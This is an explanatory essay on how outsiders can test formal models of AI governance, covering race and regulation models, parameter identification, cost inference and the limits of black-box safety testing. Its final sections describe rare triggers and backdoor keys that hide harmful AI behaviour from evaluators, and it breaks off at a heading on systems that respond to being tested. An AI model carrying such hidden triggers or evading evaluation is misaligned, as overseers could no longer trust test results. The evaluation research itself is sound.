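# Testing formal models of AI governance without access to closed AI systems

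## Formal models of AI governance and the facts they need

A formal model of AI governance is a mathematical model that predicts how AI developers, regulators or AI systems act under given rules, incentives and competition. The modeller specifies the players, their options, the order in which they move, and what each gains or loses from every outcome, then calculates what the players would choose if each pursued its own interest. Economists have long studied patent races in this way, and since the 2010s researchers have applied the method to companies competing to build advanced AI. An overview of the field, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), notes that most of these models describe winner-takes-all races and that there have been few attempts to quantify the effects of regulation.

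A formal model compares two worlds that differ only in a rule. A forecast, by contrast, gives a date or a probability for an event and need not explain why the event would happen, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), for example, models three companies racing through the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, they take 18 months when they race and 69 months under a common limit on the share of computing power that goes into research. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan predicts that it will not slow the race, because each company would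 still gain as much from speeding up.

This kind of comparison holds only if some quantities stay fixed when the rule changes: the cost of a unit of safety work, how much a company would lose in a disaster, and how sharply its chance of winning rises with its speed. These are called structural parameters. A company's present safety budget is not one, because the company might revise it in response to the new rule. In machine learning, "parameters" instead means the numbers inside a trained neural network, also called weights, and the parameter count is how many of them the network has.

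### What outsiders can see

Many of the quantities that governance models need are internal to a few companies. Most of the strongest AI systems are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them but the developer keeps the weights, training details and internal records secret. How much an outsider can learn depends on the level of access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the system's written reasoning. Grey-box access gives partial access to the system's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the network's internal activity and the ability to train it further.

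The level of access usually depends on who is investigating. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical holder of white-box access is the company that owns the model. For grey-box access it is a business that runs someone else's model in its own products, and for black-box access it is an outside regulator who arrives after an incident. The paper defines grey-box access differently from Charnock and colleagues. Its grey-box investigator has usage logs, prompts and records of the system's actions, but sees nothing inside the model.

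Outside evaluators mostly have access at the bottom of this scale, and for short periods. Charnock and colleagues report that two of them, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Deeper access depends on the developer's consent, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out. The same paper describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, logs and the company's own documents. For testing governance models, this matters at least as much as access to the weights, because even with all the weights an auditor could not work out what the company spent on safety research or how it divides revenue with the businesses that build on its product.

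### A race between teams

The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, published as a technical report in 2013 and as a journal article in 2016. In the model, n teams each try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

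A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e is called "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum capability µ determines how much skill matters relative to dropping precautions. When µ is small, a team can overtake a more skilled rival by dropping its precautions.

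Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, and that all teams have settled on the same safety level s. One team considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and a win is worth se more to it than a rival's win. Against this, it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it now runs an additional risk ε of disaster. Gain and loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives

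s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams (n) and their enmity (e) and falls as skill matters more (µ).

The safety level s that a team chooses depends on what it knows about capabilities. If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If capabilities are public, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. This is the highest level that won't prompt the runner-up to try to overtake. For two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give a probability of disaster of zero when no team knows any capability, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when all capabilities are public. With five teams, the figures are 60, 67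 and 67 percent. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that ignorance is always safest in their model, although private knowledge can be more dangerous than public knowledge when both µ and e are low.

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capabilities are private and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a larger field makes it less likely that a weak team wins.

Later models have qualified the result about information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed and react to each other. A firm that can temporarily hide its internal progress can build a longer lead before its rival responds, so secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. In Armstrong's model, teams choose only once and cannot respond to each other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models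 states competing over a dangerous military technology. These states compete less when disclosure reveals a wide gap between them and harder when it reveals that they are close. Whether openness between AI companies would make the world safer therefore depends partly on how quickly they can see and respond to each other's moves.

An outsider applying the original model to real companies would have trouble filling in its inputs. The number of teams is roughly public. Enmity depends on what each team's leaders want, and each team knows its own safety level, but an outsider may not. Capability is harder to determine, because Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams may not know even their own. They know what money and skill they have, but not how difficult the problem is. The parameter µ describes how much speed a team gains by skipping precautions on a technology that nobody has built yet.

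### A safety floor that lowers safety

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study which companies a safety rule should target. Often a general-purpose producer trains a large AI model, and a specialist adapts it to a particular use, such as medical screening. The simplest version of their formal model has one producer, one specialist and one attribute, safety, and runs in four steps.

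1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the producer (θG), for the specialist (θD), or for both.
2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue. The producer gets a share δ and the specialist the rest.
3. The producer brings the technology to safety level β0, at a cost of c0β0².
4. The specialist raises it from β0 to β1, at a cost of c1(β1 − β0)².

The finished product earns rβ1, so a safer product sells for more. The producer's profit is δrβ1 − c0β0², and the specialist's is (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)². Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

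Without regulation, the specialist adds a fixed amount of safety, (1 − δ)r/(2c1), to whatever level the producer supplies. The producer anticipates this and supplies δr/(2c0). If c0, c1 and r all equal 1, the product's final safety level is 0.5, however the companies split the revenue.

Now the regulator places a safety floor on the specialist alone, a little under 0.5, which the product already exceeds. Before, any cut in the producer's effort made the final product less safe and so reduced the producer's own revenue. With the floor in place, the specialist has to make up the shortfall or leave the market, so the producer can cut its work to the lowest level at which the specialist still finds it worthwhile to comply. The specialist then brings the product up to the floor and no further, leaving it less safe than it would have been without regulation.

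According to Laufer and colleagues, a floor on the specialist backfires if and only if it lies below the unregulated safety level and the producer earns more by doing the minimum than it earned without the rule. They prove that, with these quadratic costs, some such floor exists whenever each company gets a positive share of the revenue. A very low floor does not backfire, because the producer would lose too much revenue by dropping to it.

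In the paper's worked example, a floor of 0.49 lowers safety only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49, but the payoffs allow larger losses. If the revenue split stays at one half and the other quantities stay at 1, every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and the producer stops spending on it altogether. A floor of 0.4 lowers safety to 0.4 and cuts the specialist's profit from about 0.19 to 0.04.

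In the model, regulating both companies solves the problem. With a floor of 0.5 on the producer and 1 on the specialist, safety doubles from its unregulated level and each company's profit rises from 3/16 to 1/4. The companies could not have reached this outcome by agreement, because the specialist moves last and would gain by investing less than it had promised, which the floor prohibits. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 numerical cases in which companies invest in performance as well as safety, and found both effects again. The floor backfired when it fell mainly on the specialist and was just below the unregulated level.

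To use the result, a regulator would need to know that unregulated level, which depends on both companies' costs, on the revenue that safety brings in and, in general, on how the companies split that revenue. For example, suppose revenue is split evenly and the specialist faces a floor of 0.45. If the producer's cost c0 is 1, the unregulated level is 0.5 and the floor lowers safety. If c0 is 2, the unregulated level is 0.375 and the same floor raises safety. Each company knows its own cost and both know the split, but the regulator knows only the floor.

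### Market incentives for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) reaches a different conclusion about weak floors, finding that a minimum safety level never reduces total safety investment, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. In the model, one provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, which bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer unqualified legal advice. The provider decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm then adds its own safety training before competing for customers. Competition generally pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, while the provider may spend too little, because the fees do not pay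 it for all the benefit its safety work creates.

Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues to their model's simplified costs and lack of direct competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, each firm tops up the safety training to a target that depends on its market and its own data costs, however little the provider has done. A floor below that target gives the provider no new reason to cut back, since the firms would have filled the gap anyway. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds a fixed increment and fills gaps only if a rule forces it to. Observing how a real downstream company's safety spending changes when its supplier does less could settle the disagreement, but that evidence is in the companies' accounts. Tsoy's result covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, and it assumes that firms are alike and that enforcement is perfect.

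### Three kinds of hidden input

The table sorts the inputs of these models by who can know them. It includes Gan's model because it shows what a modeller does when the facts are missing.

| Model | Outsiders can observe or estimate | Companies know | Nobody knows for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | number of teams | safety level, enmity, some of their own capability | how much speed a team gains by cutting corners; the chance of disaster |
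| Laufer and colleagues | the safety floors | costs of safety work, revenue split, much of the revenue that safety brings in | how safe the finished product is in use |
| Tsoy | number of firms, market size, how similar their products are | cost of safety data, access fees, bargaining position | how well the provider's safety training carries over to each use |
| Gan | number of companies, growth of total computing power | shares of computing power for research and for safety | the danger at each level of capability |

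Gan fills the gaps with assumptions. The model has companies put 50 percent of their computing power into research and 5 percent into safety, and Gan set the strength of the contest between them so that racing companies would choose that 50 percent research share. The 18-month race and its 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of any company, but they affect the conclusions. At a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest for commercial leadership accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk from racing, averaged over two ways of counting. At a 25 percent chance, it accounts for 44 percent. If the race took less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would reproduce the assumed research share.

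The hidden inputs fall into three kinds, and companies have different reasons for withholding each.

Facts about the system include its parameter count and its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A governance model needs these facts when a law uses them to decide whom it covers, as the EU's AI Act does with training compute. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes both as architectural and training details. Companies keep such details secret mostly for commercial reasons. By an estimate the paper cites, better designs have roughly halved the computation needed for a given level of performance every eight months, so a rival who learned the details would save a great deal of money. OpenAI described the architecture of GPT-3 in 2020 but left it out of its GPT-4 report in 2023,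 citing the competitive landscape. Companies also have a security reason to protect a system's weights, since anyone who steals them has the system and can misuse it. Training data can expose a company to privacy and copyright claims. Keeping one fact secret also tends to mean withholding others. For example, next-word probabilities can help an outsider work out an AI model's size, so companies have a reason to withhold those too.

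Facts about the company include its costs, its spending on safety and the ways it uses AI internally. A provider that published its costs would weaken its position in the fee negotiations that Tsoy describes, and a company that published its research share would show its rivals how fast it was moving. Internal use is the least visible of these facts. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that a system used only by employees doesn't generate the user reports, press coverage and outside research that a released product does. Companies also have strong reasons to keep their best systems in-house for a time, such as speeding up their own research. According to Kwon and Casper, as of January 2026 California and New York required quarterly summaries of internal use but not the underlying test data, and neither had a mechanism for independent verification.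 In the EU, the main document covering purely internal systems was a high-level safety framework. They contrast these rules with those for nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site.

A system's dispositions are the ways it would act in situations where nobody tests it. In Armstrong's model, for example, they determine what a given safety level means, because the chance of disaster depends on what the winning AI does once it is running. A company knows its own computing power and finances, but it has no record of how its system would behave in circumstances that have not yet arisen. Some of the missing facts are therefore unknown even to the company, and collecting more data from outside may not reveal them. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would narrow it to a single value.

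Companies hold back some of what they know about their models' dispositions. One reason, according to Bucknall and colleagues, is that describing the safeguards would help people get around them. Another is that a version of the model without safeguards could do harm and damage the company's reputation if it reached the public. A third is that a system that does well in a safety test may be less useful to customers, so a company has an incentive to be vague about versions and to have evaluators test one version while it sells another.

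## When a prediction cannot be tested from outside

The secrecy of AI companies suggests a simple argument against relying on formal models of AI governance:

1. A model's predictions depend on its structural parameters, such as the cost of safety work or the loss a company would suffer in a disaster.
2. Outsiders cannot observe these parameters.
3. Nobody can test a prediction without knowing its inputs.

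Outsiders can test some of the models' predictions but not others. Some predictions are the same whatever the hidden values are, some hidden values have effects that outsiders can measure, and several observations together can contradict a model even if all its parameters are unknown.

### A company choosing its safety spending

A small model shows where the argument works and where it fails. A developer chooses an amount s to spend on safety, in units of, say, $100 million. Each unit costs c, which covers both the money and the time lost to rivals. The developer would lose L in an accident, and the chance of an accident is exp(−ks). With no spending an accident is certain, and each unit cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. The structural parameter k measures how well the spending works. At k = 1 each unit removes 63 percent of the remaining risk, and at k = 2 it removes 86 percent.

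The developer minimises its total expected cost,

cs + L·exp(−ks).

Spending slightly more costs c per unit and saves kL·exp(−ks) per unit in expected losses. The developer stops where the two are equal, which gives

s* = ln(kL/c)/k.

At that point the chance of an accident is c/(kL).

Suppose an outsider learns only that the company spends 3. Many combinations of k and L/c fit that figure, and the table compares two of them.

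| | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of L/c that gives spending of 3 | 20 | 202 |
| Chance of an accident | 5% | 0.25% |
| Spending after L doubles | 3.69 | 3.35 |
| Chance of an accident after L doubles | 2.5% | 0.12% |

In one column, safety work is weak and the company has fairly little to lose. In the other, safety work is effective and an accident would cost ten times as much. Both companies still spend 3, so the two pairs of values are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same observable data.

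For the same reason, k cannot be identified from the spending figure. A hundred years of budgets would not help if L, c and k never changed, because spending would be 3 in every budget.

*Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans, 1949) illustrates the problem using the market for a single good. In each period an economist sees one price and one quantity, at the point where the demand curve crosses the supply curve, and both curves shift for reasons that nobody records. Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the two true equations, adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation, and presents the mixture as the demand equation. Every observation satisfies both true equations, so it also satisfies the mixture. As long as the mixture slopes the way a demand curve should, no amount of data can show that it is not the true demand equation.

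### Predictions that hold for every hidden value

The outsider who knows only that spending is 3 can still predict that it will rise if a new liability law doubles L, whatever the value of k. The rise is ln 2/k, which is 0.69 at k = 1 and 0.35 at k = 2. The chance of an accident, c/(kL), halves for every value of k and c.

The prediction about direction survives even without the exponential formula. Let p(s) be any curve that links spending to the chance of an accident. Suppose the company chooses s when its loss is L, and s′ when its loss is a larger amount L′. Each choice was the cheapest at the time, so

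cs + L·p(s) ≤ cs′ + L·p(s′) and cs′ + L′·p(s′) ≤ cs + L′·p(s).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives (L′ − L)·p(s′) ≤ (L′ − L)·p(s). A larger loss therefore cannot raise the chance of an accident, and if more spending always lowers the risk, a larger loss cannot reduce spending. If a company cut its safety spending after such a law while its costs and methods stayed the same, that would contradict every version of the model.

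Some predictions of the published models also hold whatever the hidden values are. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, adding teams never makes the race safer as long as nobody knows any team's capability. Tsoy's result about minimum safety levels holds for all the costs and bargaining positions the model allows. One well-measured case of a minimum level that lowered total safety investment, in a market that met Tsoy's assumptions, would refute that result. An outsider could test it without knowing the parameters, but would still need figures for total safety investment.

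The direction of other predictions depends on a hidden value. In Laufer and colleagues' model, for example, the producer's cost determines whether a floor on the specialist lowers or raises safety. Their proof that some harmful floor exists holds for every cost, but it is of little use to a regulator who has to choose a specific floor. The argument that predictions cannot be tested from outside is therefore strongest for predictions about size, and for predictions about direction that depend on a company's costs.

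### What a change in the law reveals

Suppose the liability law passes, L doubles, and the company's spending rises from 3 to 3.35. In the model the rise equals 0.69/k, so k is 2, which could not have been worked out from any number of budgets under the old law. Before the law passed, then, L/c was 202 and the chance of an accident was 0.25 percent.

Koopmans's market has a similar solution. Suppose rainfall affects the supply of a crop through the harvest, but not how much people want to buy at a given price. As rain moves the supply curve, the crossing points trace out the demand curve, and the prankster's mixture can no longer pass for it because the mixture contains rainfall. This works only if rain affects the harvest and is independent of the other things that move demand and supply.

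A liability law has to meet similar conditions. If an insurer pays all the damages and does not raise its premiums, the law does not change L, so outsiders cannot use it to estimate k. If something else changes at the same time, the estimate will be wrong. For example, a legislature may act after a widely reported accident, when public alarm has also raised what the company would lose in the next one. Suppose L triples and k is 2, so spending rises by 0.55. An outsider who believes L only doubled will calculate that k is 1.26 and that the original chance of an accident was 2.3 percent, about nine times the true figure.

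Even if the law does not change, the outsider can report bounds, the range of values of a hidden quantity that fits the data. Spending of 3 alone gives no bounds on k, because every positive k fits with some value of L/c. But if experts agree that the chance of an accident is between 0.1 and 10 percent, then k is between 0.77 and 2.30, and doubling L would raise spending by between 0.30 and 0.90.

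That range may be enough for a decision. A legislature that wants spending to rise by at least 0.25 can pass the law without knowing k, since every value in the range gives that much. If it needs a rise of 0.5, the bounds do not show whether the law would achieve it. The bounds are only as reliable as the experts' agreement, which supplied all the information about k.

### When the spending is secret too

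Real AI companies seldom publish their safety spending, s, so an outsider might use a proxy, an observable quantity used in place of a hidden one. Suppose the number of safety staff is visible and spending is proportional to it, but outsiders don't know the cost per head. They cannot work out s or k separately, but they can work out the product ks, because doubling L raises spending by the fraction 0.69/(ks). If the staff grows by 23 percent after the law doubles L, the chance of an accident before the law was 5 percent. If it grows by 12 percent, the chance was about 0.25 percent.

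The calculation fails if the company responds to the law by giving existing engineers safety titles. The staff count would then rise more than the spending, and the outsider would conclude that the company had been more dangerous than it was.

If no proxy is available, outsiders may still be able to see accidents. The model predicts that accidents become half as frequent when L doubles, and an outsider can check that without knowing s, k or c. But even with unlimited accident records, an outsider could learn only the ratio c/k. Suppose L is 20. If k and c are both 1, the company spends 3 and has an accident 5 percent of the time. If both are 2, it spends 1.5 and has the same accident rate, and the two rates match at every other value of L too. Outsiders therefore cannot determine from accident records alone how much the company spends, or how much more it would spend under a stricter law.

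A prediction is untestable in principle if no amount of the available kind of data could test it. This depends on the kind of data as much as on the prediction, so an audit of the company's accounts would make the prediction testable. Researchers have proved a related result about testing whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its developer intended.

Other predictions can't be tested today because the right kind of data exists but there is too little of it. For example, a model may predict that doubling L halves the accident rate. If each company's year counts as one observation, researchers would need about 900 company-years before the law and 900 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 5 to 2.5 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. With six companies, that is 150 years on each side. For a fall from 0.25 to 0.125 percent, they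 would need about 19,000 company-years on each side. Koopmans kept the two problems apart by assuming unlimited observations when studying identification and leaving small-sample errors for a separate inquiry.

Finally, some predictions are merely untested so far, such as Gan's prediction that the White House accord will not slow the race. Outsiders can track how quickly released AI systems improve in the coming years, but they will also have to estimate how quickly the systems would have improved without the accord.

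### Working out secret costs from prices

Companies in most industries keep their costs secret, and economists have a standard way of estimating them. They look for the marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. A company charges more than this cost when it can, and how much more depends on its customers and its rivals. In the simplest version,

marginal cost = price × (1 − θ/ε).

Here ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales in the whole market fall when the price rises by 1 percent. θ describes the firms' conduct and is 0 if competition pushes the price down to cost and 1 if the firms act together as a monopoly. The Cournot model lies between these extremes. In it, each firm chooses its output while taking its rivals' output as given, and θ equals the firm's market share.

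Suppose AI companies charge $10 for a certain amount of text and the price elasticity of demand is 2. If they compete fiercely, the marginal cost is $10. If they collude perfectly, it is $5. If they compete as in the Cournot model, it is $8.75 for a company with a quarter of the market. The same price is consistent with all three costs, so inferring the cost requires an assumption about whether and how the companies compete.

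That assumption is often doubtful, and Rosen (2005), in *Identification and Estimation of Firms' Marginal Cost Functions*, replaces it with a range. The researcher assumes only that θ lies between two limits and may change from one period to the next, and so gets bounds on the cost. In the example, allowing any conduct from competition to monopoly puts the cost between $5 and $10. If the elasticity were 5, the bounds would narrow to $8 and $10, because a firm whose customers leave easily can't charge much above cost, whatever its conduct.

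Rosen applied the method to the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s. Weekly records of prices and shipments survive, and the average price was about 25 cents per 100 pounds. When Rosen allowed any conduct from competition to monopoly, the marginal cost of each of the three firms studied could be anything from 0 to 22 cents. Rosen then limited conduct to the range from competition to Cournot. For one firm the bounds narrowed to 11.8 and 22 cents, for another they narrowed to 21.8 and 22 cents, and for the third no cost fitted the data.

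The narrower bounds depend on an assumption that rules out collusion, which is questionable for a cartel. The result for the last firm also depended on Rosen's assumptions that demand was equally elastic all year and that each firm's marginal cost did not vary with its volume. When Rosen let demand be more elastic while the Great Lakes were open to ships, Rosen could no longer rule out a constant cost for that firm with 95 percent confidence. Letting the cost vary with volume had the same effect.

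The elasticity must also be estimated. Researchers usually do this with a variable that changes prices but not demand, such as the price of an input. Byrne, Imai and colleagues (2015), in *Instrument-free Identification and Estimation of Differentiated Products Models*, point out that such variables are hard to find. Local wages, for example, affect a firm's costs but also its customers' incomes. The paper shows that researchers can instead estimate demand and costs together using total cost figures, of the kind found in income statements and balance sheets. The method still assumes that each firm sets its price to maximise profit given its rivals' prices. Researchers have also tried inferring costs from prices in the sugar industry, where they could compare their estimates with the true costs.

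Rosen's widest bounds assume that no firm sells below its marginal cost. Rosen names predatory pricing and learning by doing as exceptions. In learning by doing, a firm sells cheaply now because producing more will lower its costs later. An AI company that sold below cost to win users would also break the assumption, and its true cost would lie above the upper bound.

The other difficulty is that prices mainly reflect costs that vary with sales. If a company checks every answer with a second AI system, the checking raises the marginal cost (the cost of one more answer) and may raise the price. Safety research done before release does not change the marginal cost, so this method could not detect it. In the safety-spending model, most of s is probably spending of this kind.

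### Contradicting a model whose parameters are all unknown

Predictions can sometimes be tested together even when their inputs are unknown, because two or more observations can conflict under every possible value of the inputs. In the safety-spending example, the first doubling of L raised spending from 3 to 3.35, which determined k. A second doubling must then raise it by the same amount, to 3.69. If spending rises to 4 instead, no values of k, L and c fit all three figures, and the model as it stands is wrong.

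The outsider can test the model without even knowing by what factor L changes. Suppose L consists of legal damages, which are public, and lost business, which is not. If the legislature raises damages by the same amount twice, the model predicts that the second increase will raise spending by less than the first, whatever the values of k, c and lost business, because it is a smaller proportion of a larger total. If spending rises more after the second increase, the outsider can reject the model without knowing any of its parameters.

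*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) explains that parameters are overidentified when there are more equations than a researcher needs to work them out. The researcher can then estimate the parameters from different subsets of the equations and check whether the estimates agree. With exactly as many equations as unknowns, the model usually fits perfectly, so the fit is not evidence for the model. Gan's model is close to this case. Gan fitted it to the assumed research share, so the model's match with that share is not evidence for it.

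A common objection to formal models is that one with enough free parameters can fit any data. Carvajal, Deb and colleagues (2013) proved in *Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model* that this is true of the Cournot model if the firms' secret costs can follow any pattern. For any record of prices and outputs in which no firm produces exactly the same amount twice, some set of cost and demand curves makes every observation a Cournot outcome, so the model could not fail a test on such data.

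They then added one restriction, which economists often assume, that a firm's marginal cost does not fall as it produces more. The costs themselves remain unknown, but two observations can now be enough to refute the model. In their example, two firms first produce 60 and 110 units at a price of 4, and later produce 50 and 100 units at a price of 10. Showing that these observations contradict the model takes four steps.

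1. In the Cournot model, each firm's profit margin on its last unit is proportional to its output. At the price of 10, the smaller firm therefore has half the larger firm's margin.
2. The larger firm's margin cannot exceed 10, because its cost cannot be negative. The smaller firm's margin is therefore at most 5, and its marginal cost at least 5.
3. Since marginal cost does not fall with output, it was also at least 5 when the smaller firm was making 60 units.
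4. The price at that time was 4, so the firm would have sold its last unit at a loss, which a Cournot firm never does.

Carvajal and colleagues ran the test on the world oil market from 1973 to 2009. They used small groups of countries and kept each period to a year or less so that costs would have little time to change. Among pairs of OPEC members over three months, 28 percent of 28,644 cases contradicted the model. With three members over six months the figure was 89 percent, and with six members over six months it was practically 100 percent. The test is strict because it counts a single pair of inconsistent observations as a failure and makes no allowance for errors in the production figures.

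Passing the test would have shown much less, because the test compares the firms' conduct with one another's and cannot measure its overall level. Data that fit the Cournot model also fit a model in which all firms collude to the same degree. If neither costs nor demand are known, any data fit perfect collusion.

Whether a model can be tested depends more on which observations it rules out than on how many parameters it has. The safety-spending model has unknown values for k, L and c, but it rules out a fall in spending when L rises. The modeller can always remove such a restriction, for example by letting k take a new value every year. The model would then fit any series of budgets but would predict nothing about the next one.

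A contradiction shows an outsider that at least one of the model's assumptions is false, but not which one. Koopmans noted that a researcher can test one part of a model only while taking the rest for granted. If spending goes to 4 after the second doubling, the exponential formula may be wrong, k may have changed, or the company may not be minimising its costs.

### Why a good fit to past data is not enough

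Outsiders can sometimes forecast correctly without knowing a model's structural parameters, by finding a reliable pattern in past data and projecting it forward. Suppose that courts have always set damages in proportion to a company's revenue, that damages make up the whole of L, and that k is 1. Safety spending then rises by 0.69 each time revenue doubles. An analyst who does not know k can plot spending against revenue, find a perfect fit and forecast next year's spending correctly.

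Now a law caps damages at their present level, when the company spends 3. When revenue doubles again, the analyst's curve predicts spending of 3.69, but the company still spends 3. The pattern existed only because of the old rule, and the analyst could not have learned this from the old data.

This is known as the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas, who set it out in his 1976 essay *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. The essay criticised the large statistical models that governments then used to compare economic policies. Lucas accepted that these models forecast well in the short run, but argued that this did not show that they could predict the effects of a new policy. Their equations summarised how firms and households had behaved under the old policy, and people change their behaviour when the policy changes.

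One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy machinery. Researchers had estimated its effect by assuming that companies would regard any credit as permanent. But if companies expect the credit to end soon, they have a strong reason to buy machinery sooner. Lucas calculated that a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the estimated effect on the stock of machinery that companies want. For a credit that comes often but never lasts, the ratio was about 7. Lucas thought that more realistic delays in investment would reduce the 4.5 somewhat. By the same reasoning, data from a permanent subsidy for AI safety work would be a poor guide to the effect of a temporary one.

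The most famous example is inflation. In past data, high inflation went with low unemployment, and many economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's model, sellers produce more when prices rise unexpectedly, because they partly mistake a general rise for a rise in the price of their own goods. Once inflation is steadily higher, they expect it, and output returns to its normal path. An economist would see a stable trade-off in the data as long as the government did not try to exploit it.

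Koopmans made the same distinction in 1949. Knowing the pattern in the data is enough for prediction as long as the structure behind it does not change. Predicting the effect of a policy that changes the structure requires knowing the structural parameters that the policy changes.

Structural parameters can be less fixed than a modeller assumes. The Uneasy Money blog post *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) recounts that Lucas wanted policy analysis to rest on "deep" parameters such as tastes and technology. As its title indicates, the post extends the critique to the models of Lucas's own school of economists.

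In the safety-spending model, k depends on technology, and a liability law could change it by giving companies a reason to develop better safety methods. Suppose k is 1 at first and spending is 3. The law doubles L, and k rises to 1.2. Spending then rises by only 0.23, since each unit now achieves more. An outsider who assumes that k stayed fixed will calculate from this small rise that k is 3 and that the chance of an accident before the law was about 0.01 percent, when it was actually 5 percent.

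## What a closed system's answers can and cannot show

Some governance models depend on the chance that an AI system breaks a rule or causes harm once people are using it. In Armstrong's race model this is the chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster, and in the safety-spending model it is the chance of an accident. No company document records it, but anyone with an account can send the system questions and count the bad answers. The count shows how often the system misbehaved on those questions, in that setting, on that day, but a governance model needs the rate in ordinary use, which may be very different.

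### Counting rare failures

If a system breaks a rule once in every 1,000 queries on average, a tester who sends 1,000 queries still has a 37 percent chance of seeing no violation. It takes about 3,000 queries to bring that chance down to 5 percent. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general formula. To have at most a probability η of missing a behaviour that occurs with probability ε, a tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε independent queries. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, that is roughly 3/ε.

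If a system follows a rule in all 3,000 test queries, that is good evidence that it breaks the rule less than once per 1,000 queries, but not that the rate is below one per million. A system that answers 100 million queries a day and breaks the rule once per million would break it 100 times a day. A test of 3,000 queries would have a 0.3 percent chance of catching a violation, and a reliable test would need 3 million queries.

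Measuring a change in the rate takes even more queries. In the safety-spending model, doubling a company's loss from an accident halves the chance of an accident. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, an outsider would need about 47,000 queries before the law and 47,000 after. Queries are cheap, so this is far more practical than waiting for thousands of company-years of accident records. But the test works only if its queries resemble what real users ask and the system treats both alike.

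### Tests that miss the conditions of use

Srivastava studies the case in which a trigger, an input feature that brings out the bad behaviour, is rare in tests and common in use. For example, a self-driving car might seldom meet snow in testing and then go to an owner in a snowy region. Suppose it snows on one test drive in 10,000 and on half of the owner's drives, and that one version of the car is safe in snow while another always fails in it. After 1,000 test drives, there is a 90 percent chance that neither version has met snow, in which case their records look the same.

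The average error of any estimate of the owner's risk is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m,

where δ is the trigger's frequency in use, L the extra harm it brings, ε its frequency in tests and m the number of tests. Here the true risk is either 0 or 50 percent, and the formula gives an average error of at least 11 percentage points.

A tester who thought of snow could test in it. Srivastava therefore also considers testers who choose each query based on earlier answers. If the triggers are scattered among the inputs as if at random, choosing queries this way doesn't help, and a tester who makes m queries finds a trigger with probability at most mε. In the worst case, whoever deploys the system holds a secret key that activates the behaviour. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no tester without the key could find the behaviour in a feasible time. These limits apply to the triggers that are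 hardest to find, and many real triggers, like snow, are easy to guess.

Access to the system's internals changes the number of samples needed if a detector can recognise the triggered state. For a detector that is right 90 percent of the time on both triggered and untriggered inputs, Srivastava's formula gives about 15,400 samples to estimate the risk in use to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. This result also assumes that the evaluator can draw samples from real use, which an outsider usually cannot do.

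### Systems that respond to being tested

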